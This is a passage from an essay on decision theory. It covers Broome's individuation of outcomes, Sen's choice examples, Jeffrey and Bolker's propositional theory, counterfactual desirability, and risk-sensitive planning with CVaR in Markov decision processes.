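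But he could never act on these three preferences. Staying at home is H₁ when the only alternative is Rome, and H₂ when the only alternative is mountaineering. If both alternatives are available, staying at home means refusing both, which is a third outcome. So no menu contains H₁ together with mountaineering or H₂, and none contains H₂ together with Rome.

Broome calls a preference practical if the person could face a choice between the two alternatives, and non-practical otherwise. Maurice's three original preferences are practical, but the three that transitivity adds are not. With enough labels, transitivity can conflict only with non-practical preferences. Broome concludes that even a moderate Humean must accept that "rationality allows a person to have any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever" (quoted in Mamou 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives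 in Decision Theory*).

The moderate Humean is in much the same position as a defender of Savage's theorem, which requires the agent to rank acts that nobody could perform. She needs Maurice to compare outcomes he could never choose between, because otherwise her axiom would not constrain his preferences.

How much of this follows depends on how the outcome is labelled. In Mamou's version of the story, Maurice doesn't want to *look* like a coward. A friend could offer him the mountaineering trip in secret, so that nobody else would know if he refused. "Home, without looking like a coward" and "mountaineering" are then on the same menu, and his prices imply that he would pay up to £50 to stay at home. If he goes mountaineering anyway, his preferences form a cycle that concern for his reputation can't explain.

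If Maurice minds *being* a coward, secrecy doesn't help, just as a pill that removes the feeling of regret doesn't help someone who minds having given up a guaranteed prize. A defender could also always add another label, such as "home, having secretly refused the mountains". Broome's conclusion is therefore correct about labels that mention the menu, but many of the reasons people give for their choices can apply on one menu but not on another that is otherwise the same.

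### Asking Maurice what he cares about

Dreier, who writes in *Rational preference* that Humeanism has "very strong attractions", accepts that transitivity governs non-practical preferences and thinks this is enough to keep it from being empty. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering because he cares about how that choice relates to staying at home. If Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational after all. If he does care, he should be able to imagine that cowardice isn't at issue and say that he would rather stay at home than climb. Some people will fail this test, so transitivity does rule out some preferences.

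Buchak classifies this as a principle of individuation by actual preferences, on which two outcomes differ if and only if the agent prefers one to the other. She contrasts it with Broome's principle and with one she finds in Philip Pettit's work, which separates outcomes by the properties the agent wants or doesn't want. Baccelli and Mongin think the appeal to actual preferences is the best of the three, because a reason an outsider can invent for Maurice may not be his own. But they ask how anyone could check it, since we would have to establish both that he draws the distinction we attribute to him and that he ranks the resulting outcomes as we suppose.

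Filipović objects that Herb can pass the test too. Suppose Herb would rather have "Fiat, having refused Renault" than Volkswagen, and has all the other non-practical preferences the test requires. Dreier must then call him rational, although his choices among the shares are still circular.

I don't think Herb can be as the example describes him. If he wants only a good return, his dislike of certain pairings gives him no reason to choose one share over another, and his three preferences can't all follow the returns he expects. According to *Can a Humean be moderate?*, he then violates a constraint that Hume recognised: if you prefer the result of one action to the result of another, and don't mind which action you perform, you should prefer the first action. If he dislikes the pairings for their own sake, a good return isn't his only aim, and his aims are strange but consistent.

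Dreier can criticise the Herb who cares only about returns, but this criticism depends on what Herb cares about. An investor with other concerns could make exactly the same choices without being open to it, so Broome's claim about practical preferences still stands.

### Mauricette, Alanis and the complete description

Mamou agrees with Dreier that Broome's remedies are too strict, but thinks Dreier looks for the justification in the wrong place. He imagines two women who make the same choices as Maurice. Mauricette prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But she would be homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet nothing suggests that she would prefer "home, having refused Rome" to the mountains. Alanis is like Mauricette except that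 she does have this preference, because she would be so relieved not to be homesick in Rome. She therefore passes the test, but for a reason unrelated to cowardice.

| Person | Option whose value depends on the menu | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice | Home | Home having refused Rome; Rome; mountains; home having refused the mountains |
| Mauricette | Rome | Rome having refused the mountains; mountains; home; Rome having refused home |

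Mauricette's case shows that the test can't concern the same outcome for everyone. Dreier could amend it to cover each outcome that the agent divides, but Mamou objects that the agent would then have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before she could claim to be rational. Alanis's case is a weaker counterexample. Her finer preferences are consistent, so the test gives the right result for her even if it doesn't identify what explains her choices. Mamou allows that non-practical preferences may sometimes be evidence that an agent is rational.

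Maurice and Mauricette choose differently when offered all three options, so we may not need imaginary comparisons to tell them apart. Maurice goes to Rome, because he would be a coward if he stayed at home when he could go to the mountains. Mauricette goes to the mountains, because she would be homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. Anyone can offer them these three options, and the result tests each explanation against a choice that was not used to construct it.

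Mamou's own answer to Broome is that decision theory always assumes that outcomes are described completely. In a textbook example where an agent bets on the colour of a ball, we assume that she doesn't also care how pretty the ball is, since the outcomes would otherwise have to mention it. Maurice can say that the three outcomes include everything he cares about, or that the four do, but not both. His preferences are irrational if the three are complete, but consistent if the four are. A separate theory of representation has to determine which description is right. Moderate Humeanism applies only after the description is settled, so on Mamou's view it can neither endorse nor reject Broome's remedies.

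He makes the same point about an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. Most subjects prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the certain option is that 400 people die, most prefer the gamble. The two pairs of options are the same if only the numbers of deaths and their probabilities matter. We can call the subjects inconsistent only if we assume that nothing else matters to them, not even a difference between "being saved" and "not dying".

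This explains why Maurice can't switch descriptions whenever it suits him, but it mostly moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, the theory of representation. Filipović points out that if this theory allows whatever the agent finds relevant, it will allow Herb's labels. If it excludes some of what the agent finds relevant, it requires a judgment about what people care about, as Broome said it must. Mamou admits that a general argument against Humeanism might succeed at this stage.

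Filipović prefers to give up the finer outcomes and accept that transitivity holds only in some domains. He claims that this keeps the axiom strong and plausible, whereas the usual proposals for dividing outcomes make it either too permissive or unjustified. But the list of domains would need its own defence, and it is hard to see how to decide whether Maurice's holiday falls within one of them without asking whether cowardice is a good reason.

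### Polite guests and alarming hosts

Amartya Sen's 1993 examples concern the contraction property, a condition even more basic than transitivity. It requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it when we remove some of the others. Anyone who always picks the highest available option in a fixed ranking satisfies this condition. Maurice violates it because he chooses Rome when all three options are available but chooses to stay home when we remove the mountains.

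In one of Sen's examples, a guest chooses a piece of cake before someone else does. She wants to be polite, so she never takes the largest piece. She takes the medium piece when there is a small, a medium and a large one, but the small piece when there are only the small and the medium. Sen wanted to show that purely formal conditions on choice don't capture everything we mean by rationality, but we can also save the property by redescribing the cake.

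One way to describe the outcomes is to include what remains for the other person. "The medium piece, leaving the small one" is then a different outcome from "the medium piece, leaving the small and the large one". The two menus have no outcomes in common, so the property doesn't constrain her choices. Another way is to describe each piece only by its rank. She then chooses "second-largest" from both the menu of two and the menu of three.

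Baccelli and Mongin object that the property holds only vacuously under both descriptions. That is true of the first but does not seem true of the second. The longer menu also contains "largest" and "second-largest", so the property applies, and it requires her to choose "second-largest" from the short menu because she chose it from the long one. So the axiom implies the puzzling choice, as they wanted it to in the Allais case. However, describing pieces only by rank leaves out how much cake she gets, which she probably cares about too.

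They also complain that such redescriptions are insular, meaning that they ignore the theories economists have built for these cases. In one, by Bossert and Suzumura, a norm removes the forbidden options before the agent chooses from the rest. Baccelli and Mongin adapt the contraction property to this theory and find that it is again vacuous for the guest, because manners forbid the medium piece when it is the larger of two.

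A condition that doesn't constrain one pair of choices can still constrain others. Suppose one plate has pieces of 80, 100 and 120 grams, and another has pieces of 80, 100 and 150 grams. Good manners rule out only the largest piece on each plate, so the adapted property requires the guest to make the same choice from both. Taking 100 grams from the first and 80 from the second would violate the property, even though both choices are polite.

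Sen's other example involves an acquaintance who invites someone to tea. She accepts. If he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away. Here the longer menu gives her information. Suppose tea in a house without cocaine has a utility of 1 to her, staying away 0, and tea in a house with cocaine −4. If p is her probability that he keeps cocaine, accepting the invitation to tea is worth

(1 − p)·1 + p·(−4) = 1 − 5p,

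so she accepts if p is below one-fifth. His second offer raises p almost to 1, and she declines. A theory of Bossert's works in a similar way, by treating "tea" as a set of possible outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin grant that this solves the problem of insularity, but add that the contraction property again holds vacuously, because the uncertain tea on the first menu is no longer on the second.

That matters less here than it did for Maurice, because the invited guest's reason doesn't depend on which options she is offered. A neighbour could tell her about the cocaine, and she should then decline an invitation that offers only tea. If she still accepts, the explanation is wrong.

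### Doing without limits

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks the search for limits is a mistake. In his view, much of the dispute is verbal. Economists want laws of supply and demand, so they define utility over material goods, and people who care about politeness or regret then look like counterexamples. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue goals, whatever they are, so their utility function covers everything the agent ultimately cares about.

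Schwarz argues against the principle of individuation with the example of an agent who prefers x to y although rationality requires her to be indifferent. She chooses x over y and will even pay to do so. The principle gives the two outcomes the same utility, so it implies that she violates expected utility theory by paying. He responds that she is acting as she should, given her preference, and that the preference itself is irrational.

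This seems right, but it counts only against Broome's first remedy, the principle of individuation. Under his second, the rational requirement of indifference, x and y are different outcomes and the preference between them is irrational. Broome regarded the two remedies as essentially the same condition. The same people count as irrational under both, but the fault lies in their choices under the principle of individuation and in their desires under the requirement of indifference.

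Schwarz readily accepts the emptiness problem. He says that for any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way, and behaving that way is a good means to her goal. As a result, nobody can call a set of choices incoherent without first knowing what the agent wants. The investor who refuses a free ticket because of its variance is consistent if she minds variance for its own sake, but mistaken if she wants only money.

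Schwarz denies that this makes redescription unsystematic. He argues that we can fix in advance how finely to describe outcomes. One of his suggestions is that an outcome is a complete possible world, which includes everything that would be true if the agent performed the act. This leaves out nothing that Maurice cares about. But a complete world also settles the weather, the menu and the option he refused, so the same world can't be an act's outcome in two different states, and every constant act becomes contradictory. Someone who describes outcomes this fully can hardly keep Savage's field of acts. Schwarz's other suggestion takes its account of value from Jeffrey, whose theory does not require that field of acts.

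## Ranking only what the agent thinks possible: Jeffrey and Bolker

If an outcome is a complete possible world, as Schwarz suggests, most of Savage's acts are contradictions. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a theory that avoids this problem, because its agent ranks propositions she thinks might be true instead of functions from states to outcomes. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms in 1966. An agent who cares about regret or fairness can satisfy them, but one who scores gambles by mean and variance can't.

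### Propositions in place of acts

Jeffrey treated states, outcomes and acts alike as propositions, such as "it rains", "I get wet" and "I take an umbrella", because the same thing can be a state for one agent and an outcome for another. In an example from Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), rain is a state to a farmer but an outcome to a shaman who dances for it. An act is a proposition the agent can make true at will. We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true.

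The utility of a proposition measures how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the market trader gives a wet Saturday a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 6, and a snowy one a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 0. Learning that Saturday will be wet or snowy then has a utility of 2.4/0.6 = 4. The same formula gives the value of an act as the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities if she performs it.

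The propositions an agent ranks in this theory need not be final outcomes. One of Savage's outcomes was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome notes that a swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these are. Bolker assumed that we can always divide a proposition further in this way, so his version contains no proposition that describes a complete world.

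The field of preference needs to be closed only under logical operations. If it contains A and B, it also contains "not A" and "A or B", with contradictions left out. In Broome's example of a coin that determines the weather, Savage's agent must rank an act that produces fine weather if the coin lands heads and rain if it lands tails. Jeffrey's agent instead ranks the proposition "heads and fine weather, or tails and rain", which could easily be true by coincidence, so she doesn't have to imagine that the coin controls the weather.

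Jeffrey's agent also ranks the consistent proposition that either "nothing with regret" or plain "nothing" happened, instead of the contradictory gambles that mixed the two.

The new field can be larger than Savage's. The traveller's three acts (flying, taking the train and staying at home) and three states make nine possible combinations. Joining any number of these with "or" produces 511 propositions, compared with 64 acts in Savage's theory. All 511 propositions could be true, but 40 of the 64 acts were impossible.

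### Good news and good decisions

Ranking acts by how welcome they would be as news can lead to odd choices. In an example Broome takes from the philosopher David Lewis, you and your twin must each act nice or nasty. You care only about your own payoff, and you know the two of you think alike.

| Your act | Your payoff if your twin acts nice | Your payoff if your twin acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | 5 | 0 |
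| Nasty | 7 | 1 |

If you are 90 per cent sure that your twin will do whatever you do, acting nice has a value of 0.9·5 = 4.5 and acting nasty has a value of 0.1·7 + 0.9·1 = 1.6. Yet you do better by acting nasty whatever your twin does, and your choice has no effect on hers. Most people conclude that you should act nasty. Broome accepts that valuing acting nice more highly is a serious weakness in a theory of decision, but not in a theory of how good things would be. You would be right to feel pleased if you learned that you were going to act nice.

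The difficulty arises only when an act is evidence about a state that it doesn't influence. The trader's choice of stock doesn't influence Saturday's weather and isn't evidence about it, so in her case Jeffrey's formula gives the ordinary expected utility.

### Averaging and impartiality

The formula takes the agent's probabilities and utilities as given. Bolker started from her preferences and proved that they fit the formula, for some probabilities and utilities, if they are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy two more axioms:

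- Averaging: if A and B exclude each other and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" comes strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
- Impartiality: suppose that A, B and C exclude one another, that A and B are equally good and C is not, and that "A or C" is as good as "B or C". Then "A or D" is as good as "B or D" for every D that excludes both A and B.

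Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, defend averaging on the grounds that no proposition can be better than the best way for it to be true, or worse than the worst. Broome points out that averaging is a much weaker condition than independence, which covers mixtures in any proportion. In Jeffrey's theory, two propositions combine only in proportion to the probabilities they already have.

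The impartiality axiom concerns how preferences reveal probabilities. Suppose A and B both have a utility of 0, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, and C has a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.2. Then "A or C" has a utility of 5 and "B or C" has a utility of only 4, because C makes up a smaller share of the second. If A and B were equally probable, "A or C" and "B or C" would have the same utility. The axiom requires this test of equal probability to give the same answer whichever proposition we use as C.

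Broome admits that this explanation relies on the formula the axiom is supposed to help establish. He adds that Savage's postulate about the size of the prize in a bet has the same fault.

### One ranking, two sets of beliefs

Because Jeffrey's agent ranks no artificial gambles, her preferences tell us less about her. Give the proposition that is always true a utility of 0. If P and U fit her preferences, so do

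P′(A) = P(A)·[1 + c·U(A)] and U′(A) = U(A) / [1 + c·U(A)]

for any number c that keeps 1 + c·U(A) positive for every proposition A. (Multiplying every utility by the same positive number also changes nothing.) The table shows two descriptions of the market trader, related in this way with c = ¼.

| Saturday's takings | Probability, first description | Utility, first description | Probability, second description | Utility, second description |
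|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1/4 | 2 | 3/8 | 1.33 |
| Middling | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Low | 1/4 | −2 | 1/8 | −4 |

In the first description, she thinks high and low takings are equally likely, and low takings are as bad as high takings are good. In the second, she thinks high takings are three times as likely as low ones, but low takings are three times as bad as high takings are good. She ranks every proposition in the same order under both descriptions. For example, "middling or low" is worth −0.67 in the first and −0.8 in the second, and it ranks between middling and low takings in both.

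The bets of the husband in Aumann's example left a similar doubt about his beliefs, but Savage could settle on one probability function by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. In Jeffrey's theory, a range of probability functions can fit the agent's preferences even after a convention about utility is fixed.

The exception is an agent whose utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then only c = 0 keeps all the probabilities positive. Savage's theory excludes such agents. If prizes could be as good as we like, we could build a gamble of infinite value by making each prize twice as good as the one before and half as likely. Jeffrey's agent needn't rank that gamble, because Jeffrey's theory doesn't let us assign probabilities artificially. But Broome can't find a clear account of what makes someone's preferences unlimited in this way, and he calls Jeffrey's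 condition for it "intuitively opaque".

### Why a variance penalty still fails

Someone who penalises variance might hope that these weaker axioms permit her objective. She scores a proposition by the mean of her payoff minus λ times its variance. Let A be the proposition that she certainly gets nothing, and B the proposition that she gets a gamble with mean m and variance v. If m = λv, A and B both score 0.

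Now suppose she thinks A and B are equally likely, and learns only that one of them is true. Her payoff has a mean of m/2. Its variance is v/2 + m²/4, where the second term comes from not knowing which mean applies. The score of "A or B" is therefore

m/2 − λ·(v/2 + m²/4) = −λm²/4,

because m/2 and λv/2 cancel out. This is below 0 unless m is 0, so "A or B" is worse than both A and B, and averaging forbids that.

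For example, suppose λ is 0.2 and her uncle has posted her an envelope. It is equally likely to be empty or to contain a bet on a coin toss that wins £7.20 or loses 80 pence. The bet has a mean of £3.20 and a variance of 16, so it scores 0, the same as an empty envelope. But the unopened envelope scores −0.51, so she would be sorry to hear that it was in the post, even though she wouldn't mind learning that it was empty or that it contained the bet.

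All of this could happen, so she can't reply that the axiom relies on impossible acts. Considering only portfolios with normal returns doesn't help her either, because if two of these are in the field, the proposition that she has one or the other is too.

Other penalties fail in the same way. The market trader subtracts half the standard deviation, so if she scores A and B at 0 each, she scores "A or B" at −m/4. Buchak's gambler valued a coin toss between two things worth £25 each at only £18.75.

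One kind of risk aversion satisfies both of Bolker's axioms, the kind in the weighted-linear theory that Williamson and Bottomley defend. This is because multiplying each outcome's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives another probability function. Using that function in Jeffrey's formula produces exactly the values that the weighted-linear theory does. But this also means that we can't tell an agent's caution from pessimism by her preferences among propositions.

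The investor can also satisfy Averaging if the risk she dislikes is something that happens. Suppose her uncle tossed a coin to decide what to send, and she dislikes having her affairs settled by chance. She then ranks "nothing, after a coin toss" below plain "nothing", and the envelope contains one of two things that are each worse than A and B. Averaging allows her to rank the envelope below both A and B. This doesn't help a fund manager who uses variance only to compare portfolios.

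### Ann, Bob and what would have happened

Regret and fairness are easier to describe as features of the world. Suppose Ann and Bob need a kidney equally badly, and the hospital has only one. Most people think it is better to toss a fair coin than to simply give the kidney to one of them. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a problem of this kind to argue against expected utility theory. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney", the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of their utilities, which can't be higher than both. Bradley and Stefánsson note that the coin toss can't rank above both outcomes under Buchak's rule either, because the rule never assigns a gamble a higher value than its best prize.

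Jeffrey's formula has the same problem if we use only those two propositions. But the theory doesn't require "Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss" to have the same value as "Bob gets the kidney". We could label one outcome "fair" and the other "unfair". This doesn't satisfy Bradley and Stefánsson, because it doesn't explain what makes the toss fair. They say the toss is fair because Ann had a chance, meaning that she would have received the kidney if the coin had landed the other way. So they extend the theory to include propositions about what would have happened. Jeffrey had tried to do this, and in 1991 he said he expected the problem to be unsolvable.

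Someone who knows that a coin landed heads may still care that Ann would have got the kidney if it had landed tails. The ordinary conditional "If the coin landed tails, Ann got the kidney" can't express this. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore represent each possibility by a list of worlds instead of a single world. The first is the actual world, and the others are the worlds that would have been actual under various suppositions. A proposition is a set of these lists, so Bolker's theorem still applies to propositions.

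The values in the next table are only an illustration.

| Who gets the kidney | Who would have got it if the coin had landed the other way | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Ann | 1 |
| Ann | Bob | 1 |
| Bob | Bob | 0 |
| Ann | Ann | 0 |

Tossing the coin leads to the first or second row, so its value is ½·1 + ½·1 = 1. Giving the kidney to Bob whatever happens leads to the third row and has a value of 0. The preference for the coin toss therefore satisfies averaging.

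They treat Allais's choices the same way. In their version, the first choice is between £2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of £2,500, a 66 per cent chance of £2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between a 34 per cent chance of £2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of £2,500. The riskier option pays £9 more on average in both choices. Suppose someone values pounds at face value, but finds it worse to get nothing when she could have chosen a guaranteed prize. If it is worse by more than £900, she takes the certain £2,400 in the first choice and the riskier option in the second, as most people do.

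The word "guaranteed" is essential here, as it was in the earlier redescription, because if one draw settles every lottery, "I got nothing but would have won" can be true in both choices.

### The assumptions they drop

Economists have often defended the sure-thing principle with an argument that Paul Samuelson gave in 1952. A coin lands either heads or tails, so what you would get on tails shouldn't "contaminate" your choice of what to get on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson find two separate assumptions in this argument. One, which they call ethical actualism, is that only what actually happens matters. The other, separability, is that the value of what would happen on heads doesn't depend on what would happen on tails.

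Someone could accept the second without the first. A friend of Bob's might always be a little happier if Bob would have got the kidney on tails, whoever gets it on heads. She cares about what merely might have been, but she can value the outcomes on heads and tails separately. People who want a fair lottery can't, because for them it is better that Bob would have got the kidney on tails only if Ann gets it on heads.

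Bradley and Stefánsson prove that expected utility theory, as they formulate it, requires both assumptions, and that Jeffrey's axioms require neither. Their formulation also requires what would happen under one supposition to be probabilistically independent of what would happen under another. They think this requirement is implausible. If you know that exactly one of two boxes contains a prize and learn that you would win by opening the left one, you can infer that you would not win by opening the right one.

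A follower of Savage can answer that the formula is meant for states outside the agent's control, whereas opening a box is within it. The example therefore seems to count against using the formula for every set of suppositions more than against Savage's own use of it. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that a narrower formulation would limit their results. But they object that a theory restricted to cases where missed possibilities don't matter wouldn't apply to the people Allais and Diamond described.

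### Mongin and Baccelli's criticisms

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley uses Jeffrey's theory to reorganise all of decision theory, partly because he thinks it demands less than Savage's. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, doubt that it does. They think that treating states, outcomes and acts as the same kind of object does not solve the problem of how to define them. Bolker's assumptions about the field are also so specific that only one mathematical structure satisfies them. Later theorists have adapted Savage's theorem to a finite number of states, but the finite versions of Bolker's theorem do not show how far the preferences fix the probabilities.

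They also criticise the exclusion of propositions with zero probability. Averaging requires this exclusion, because adding a zero-probability proposition to another would leave the other's value unchanged. But in game theory, a threat may deter a move so effectively that the move has zero probability, even though the players avoid it only because they have considered what would follow.

Mongin and Baccelli's most serious objection concerns the looseness of the probabilities. When Bradley derives expected utility as a special case, he multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the outcome in that state. This can go wrong, as the two descriptions of the market trader show. Suppose a friend offers to toss a coin and then give the trader money or take it from her, so that her takings are high on heads and low on tails. If the coin tells her nothing about how good Saturday will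 be, heads has a probability of ½ in both descriptions. In the first, the offer has a value of ½·2 + ½·(−2) = 0, the same as middling takings. In the second, it has a value of ½·1.33 + ½·(−4) = −1.33, which is worse than middling takings.

The two descriptions fit the same preferences among propositions. If she is indifferent between the coin toss and middling takings, she maximises expected utility according to the first description but not the second. So such a preference ranking doesn't determine whether she is averse to risk, which seems a serious drawback in a theory meant for evaluating expected utility from outside.

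The philosopher James Joyce repairs this by also asking the agent which propositions she thinks more probable, and requiring the answers to fit her preferences. That fixes a single probability function. Mongin and Baccelli reply that this departs from the main tradition of decision theory, which derives beliefs from preferences alone. The departure will bother an economist who observes only choices, but it need not bother anyone who thinks people can have beliefs that their choices don't reveal.

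Mongin and Baccelli also argue against writing regret or disappointment into the Allais choices, whichever theory one uses. They split each draw in the gambles with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million into two stages. Gambles 2 and 4 both give an 11 per cent chance of playing the same second lottery; otherwise, Gamble 2 pays $500,000 and Gamble 4 pays nothing. Someone who reaches the second lottery and loses has missed the same $2.5 million in both cases, and what she would have received at the first stage is no longer relevant. They ask why losing should feel worse in one case than in the other.

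This works well against disappointment, but less well against regret over a guaranteed prize. The person who chose Gamble 2 turned down a guaranteed $500,000 before the first stage, and reaching the second stage doesn't change that. Mongin and Baccelli think a more roundabout argument would cover regret too, but it would have to show that she shouldn't care about what she refused.

### Subjective naturalism

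*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Jeffrey's theory for a different reason. It starts from the idea that an agent is a physical part of the world it thinks about, and sets two conditions for a model of the agent's beliefs and preferences. Richness requires the model to cover every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself. Austerity requires it to include only events that the agent thinks are possible.

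Jeffrey's theory meets both conditions, and Savage's meets neither. Savage treats acts and states as separate kinds of thing, so his agent has no probability for "I will sell ice cream". The agent also has to rank acts such as deciding by a coin toss whether there is a nuclear attack. Another post, *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, asks whether people and AI systems must come to resemble expected utility maximisers as they get smarter. A comment on it recommends Jeffrey's theory, for similar reasons, as an alternative model that they might follow.

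Some readers of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* questioned how austere the theory is. One thought that it requires the agent's preferences to have much more structure than Savage does. The traveller's example supports this, since there are 511 propositions to rank even with impossible ones excluded. Another reader objected that an event with probability zero can still happen, since a constant of nature might have any of infinitely many values, each with probability zero. Bolker's field avoids this case because it includes propositions that the constant lies in some range, but none that it has one exact value.

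The hardest objection is that a model that leaves out whatever the agent is certain won't happen also seems to leave out counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if she had chosen differently. In reply, a commenter accepts that a strong version of austerity has this result, and welcomes it. Suppose you repeatedly choose between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and see afterwards what was in both. "I should have entered the other room" is useful only as a lesson for the next choice, so we can restate it as a claim about the future. The commenter concedes that not every use of counterfactuals can be restated like this.

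Regret and fairness seem to be among the exceptions. Someone who loses a lottery she will never play again has no next choice to improve, and it matters that Ann had a chance at the kidney even if the hospital never faces such a case again. But Bradley and Stefánsson's lists of worlds suggest that austerity doesn't have to exclude these thoughts. A world the agent knows is not actual can still appear later in a list, as the world that would have been actual if the coin had landed tails. The whole list describes a way things might really be, and she can give it a positive probability.

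Another comment raised two puzzles about agents whose choices can be predicted. In transparent Newcomb, a predictor puts a fortune in one box only if it predicts that you will take that box and leave a second one, which holds $1,000. You see the contents of both before you choose. The commenter asked whether an austere agent would get no more than $1,000 the first time, and only then learn to choose differently. In counterfactual mugging, a coin has landed tails and the predictor asks you for money. If the coin had landed heads, it would have paid you far more, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. An agent that ignores heads because it is now impossible has no reason to pay.

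An agent in an austere model can still prepare for these cases. Before the toss, heads and tails are both possible, so the agent can consider the proposition "I am someone who pays on tails" and may find that it would be good news. But if the agent learns about the arrangement only after the coin has landed, an austere model gives it no reason to pay. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the agent should still care about a prize it can no longer win.

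## Artificial agents that plan over many steps with a risk penalty

Planning software faces a milder version of counterfactual mugging whenever its objective penalises variance or tail losses. It scores a whole plan before anything happens but acts one step at a time, and by the later steps some of the possibilities included in the score can no longer happen.

### What a planner can bring about

Researchers usually model such tasks as a Markov decision process. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) uses a version in which the agent takes a fixed number of steps. At each step, the agent is in one of finitely many states and picks one of finitely many actions. The state and action together determine the probabilities of its reward and next state. A state here is the agent's situation, such as a robot's position, so unlike Savage's states it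 may depend on the agent's earlier actions. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards.

Each policy produces one probability distribution over returns. These distributions are the agent's achievable acts, and the agent can plan without ranking any others. If its objective causes problems among them, acts that the agent could never perform can't be the explanation.

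### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose an agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between 4 for certain and a gamble that yields 10 or 0 with equal probability. The agent scores each distribution of outcomes by the average of its worst half, which is conditional value at risk with the sign reversed.

| Plan | Possible returns | Score before the toss | Score after tails |
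|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 4 on tails | 10 or 4, equally likely | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble on tails | 10 with probability ¾, 0 with probability ¼ | 5 | 0 |

Before the toss, the gambling plan has a one-in-four chance of ending with 0, so the worst half of its outcomes is split equally between 0 and 10 and averages 5. After tails, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is all zeros and averages 0, so the agent takes the 4 it had planned to refuse.

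This violates the independence axiom over successive steps. The coin flip mixes both options with the same 50% chance of 10, which changes how the agent ranks them.

An agent that expects to change its mind will pay to prevent it. A guaranteed fee lowers the score by exactly its amount, so the agent would pay any fee below 1 to have the 4 removed from its menu on tails. If the fee is 0.5, it ends up with 9.5 or −0.5, when it could have had 10 or 0 with the same probabilities by gambling when the time came.

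### Committing, foreseeing and scoring each step

Designers can deal with the reversal by building an agent that commits to its plan. Such an agent finds the best policy at the start and then follows it without reconsidering. It doesn't have to store the whole plan, because the average of the worst share q of cases is the highest value, over all thresholds z, of

z − (1/q)·E[max(z − X, 0)],

where X is the return. The expectation is the average shortfall from the threshold. In the coin problem the best threshold is 10, which gives 10 − 2·(¼·10) = 5. From then on, the agent only has to keep its expected shortfall from 10 as small as possible. On tails the gamble has an expected shortfall of 5 and the certain 4 has a shortfall of 6, so it gambles as planned.

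If rewards arrive along the way, the agent subtracts each one from its threshold. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) takes this approach and finds the optimum by working backwards over every combination of state and remaining threshold. The resulting policy can be deterministic.

Once it has a threshold, the committed agent maximises expected utility, with a utility function that rises linearly up to the threshold and is flat above it. Unusually, this function can depend on chance events before the choice. If the agent chooses between 4 and the gamble with no coin toss beforehand, the best threshold is 4, and it takes the 4. It can therefore treat the same two options differently because of a coin that has already landed. This violates the requirement in Hammond's argument that behaviour depend only on what lies ahead.

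Buchak answered a similar objection by saying that a person who can keep to a plan will carry out the best one. That reply seems stronger for a machine, because engineers can store the threshold where no later calculation will change it. But if they restart the machine after tails and let it plan from scratch, it will compute a threshold of 4 and reverse its earlier decision.

A committed agent doesn't always need to keep a running total of its rewards. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that, for an agent deciding when to stop and collect a single payoff, a rule that depends only on the current state and time is optimal if the fixed threshold is chosen correctly. Similarly, in the coin problem, "gamble on tails" requires no memory of earlier rewards. The agent fails to follow this policy only if, after the coin lands tails, it works out what would be best from that point on.

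An agent that foresees the reversal predicts that it will take the 4, so it scores its prospects at 4 instead of 5. Its own behaviour never surprises it, but it pays to have the 4 removed and so, like Gustafsson's job candidate, pays for something it could have had for free.

The remaining design applies the risk measure at each step. On tails, the agent values gambling at 0 and the alternative at 4, so it gives tails a value of 4. The coin flip then leads to 10 or 4, and the worst half of those outcomes is 4. If the agent were forced to gamble, it would value both tails and the whole problem at 0. This agent never reverses its plan and never pays to bind itself.

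However, *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* notes that applying the measure repeatedly generally changes the objective. The change can be drastic. Suppose a game pays £1 for each head in ten tosses of a fair coin. The average of the worst half of the possible totals is about £3.77. An agent that considers only the worse half of the outcomes at each toss assumes every toss will land tails, so it values the game at nothing. If the same agent saw only the final total, it would apply the measure once and value the game at about £3.77.

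Committing to a plan therefore seems better for a machine that will finish its task without interruption. Scoring risk step by step suits a machine that must often replan, if its designers can accept how cautious it becomes.

### Variance and a puzzle about sums

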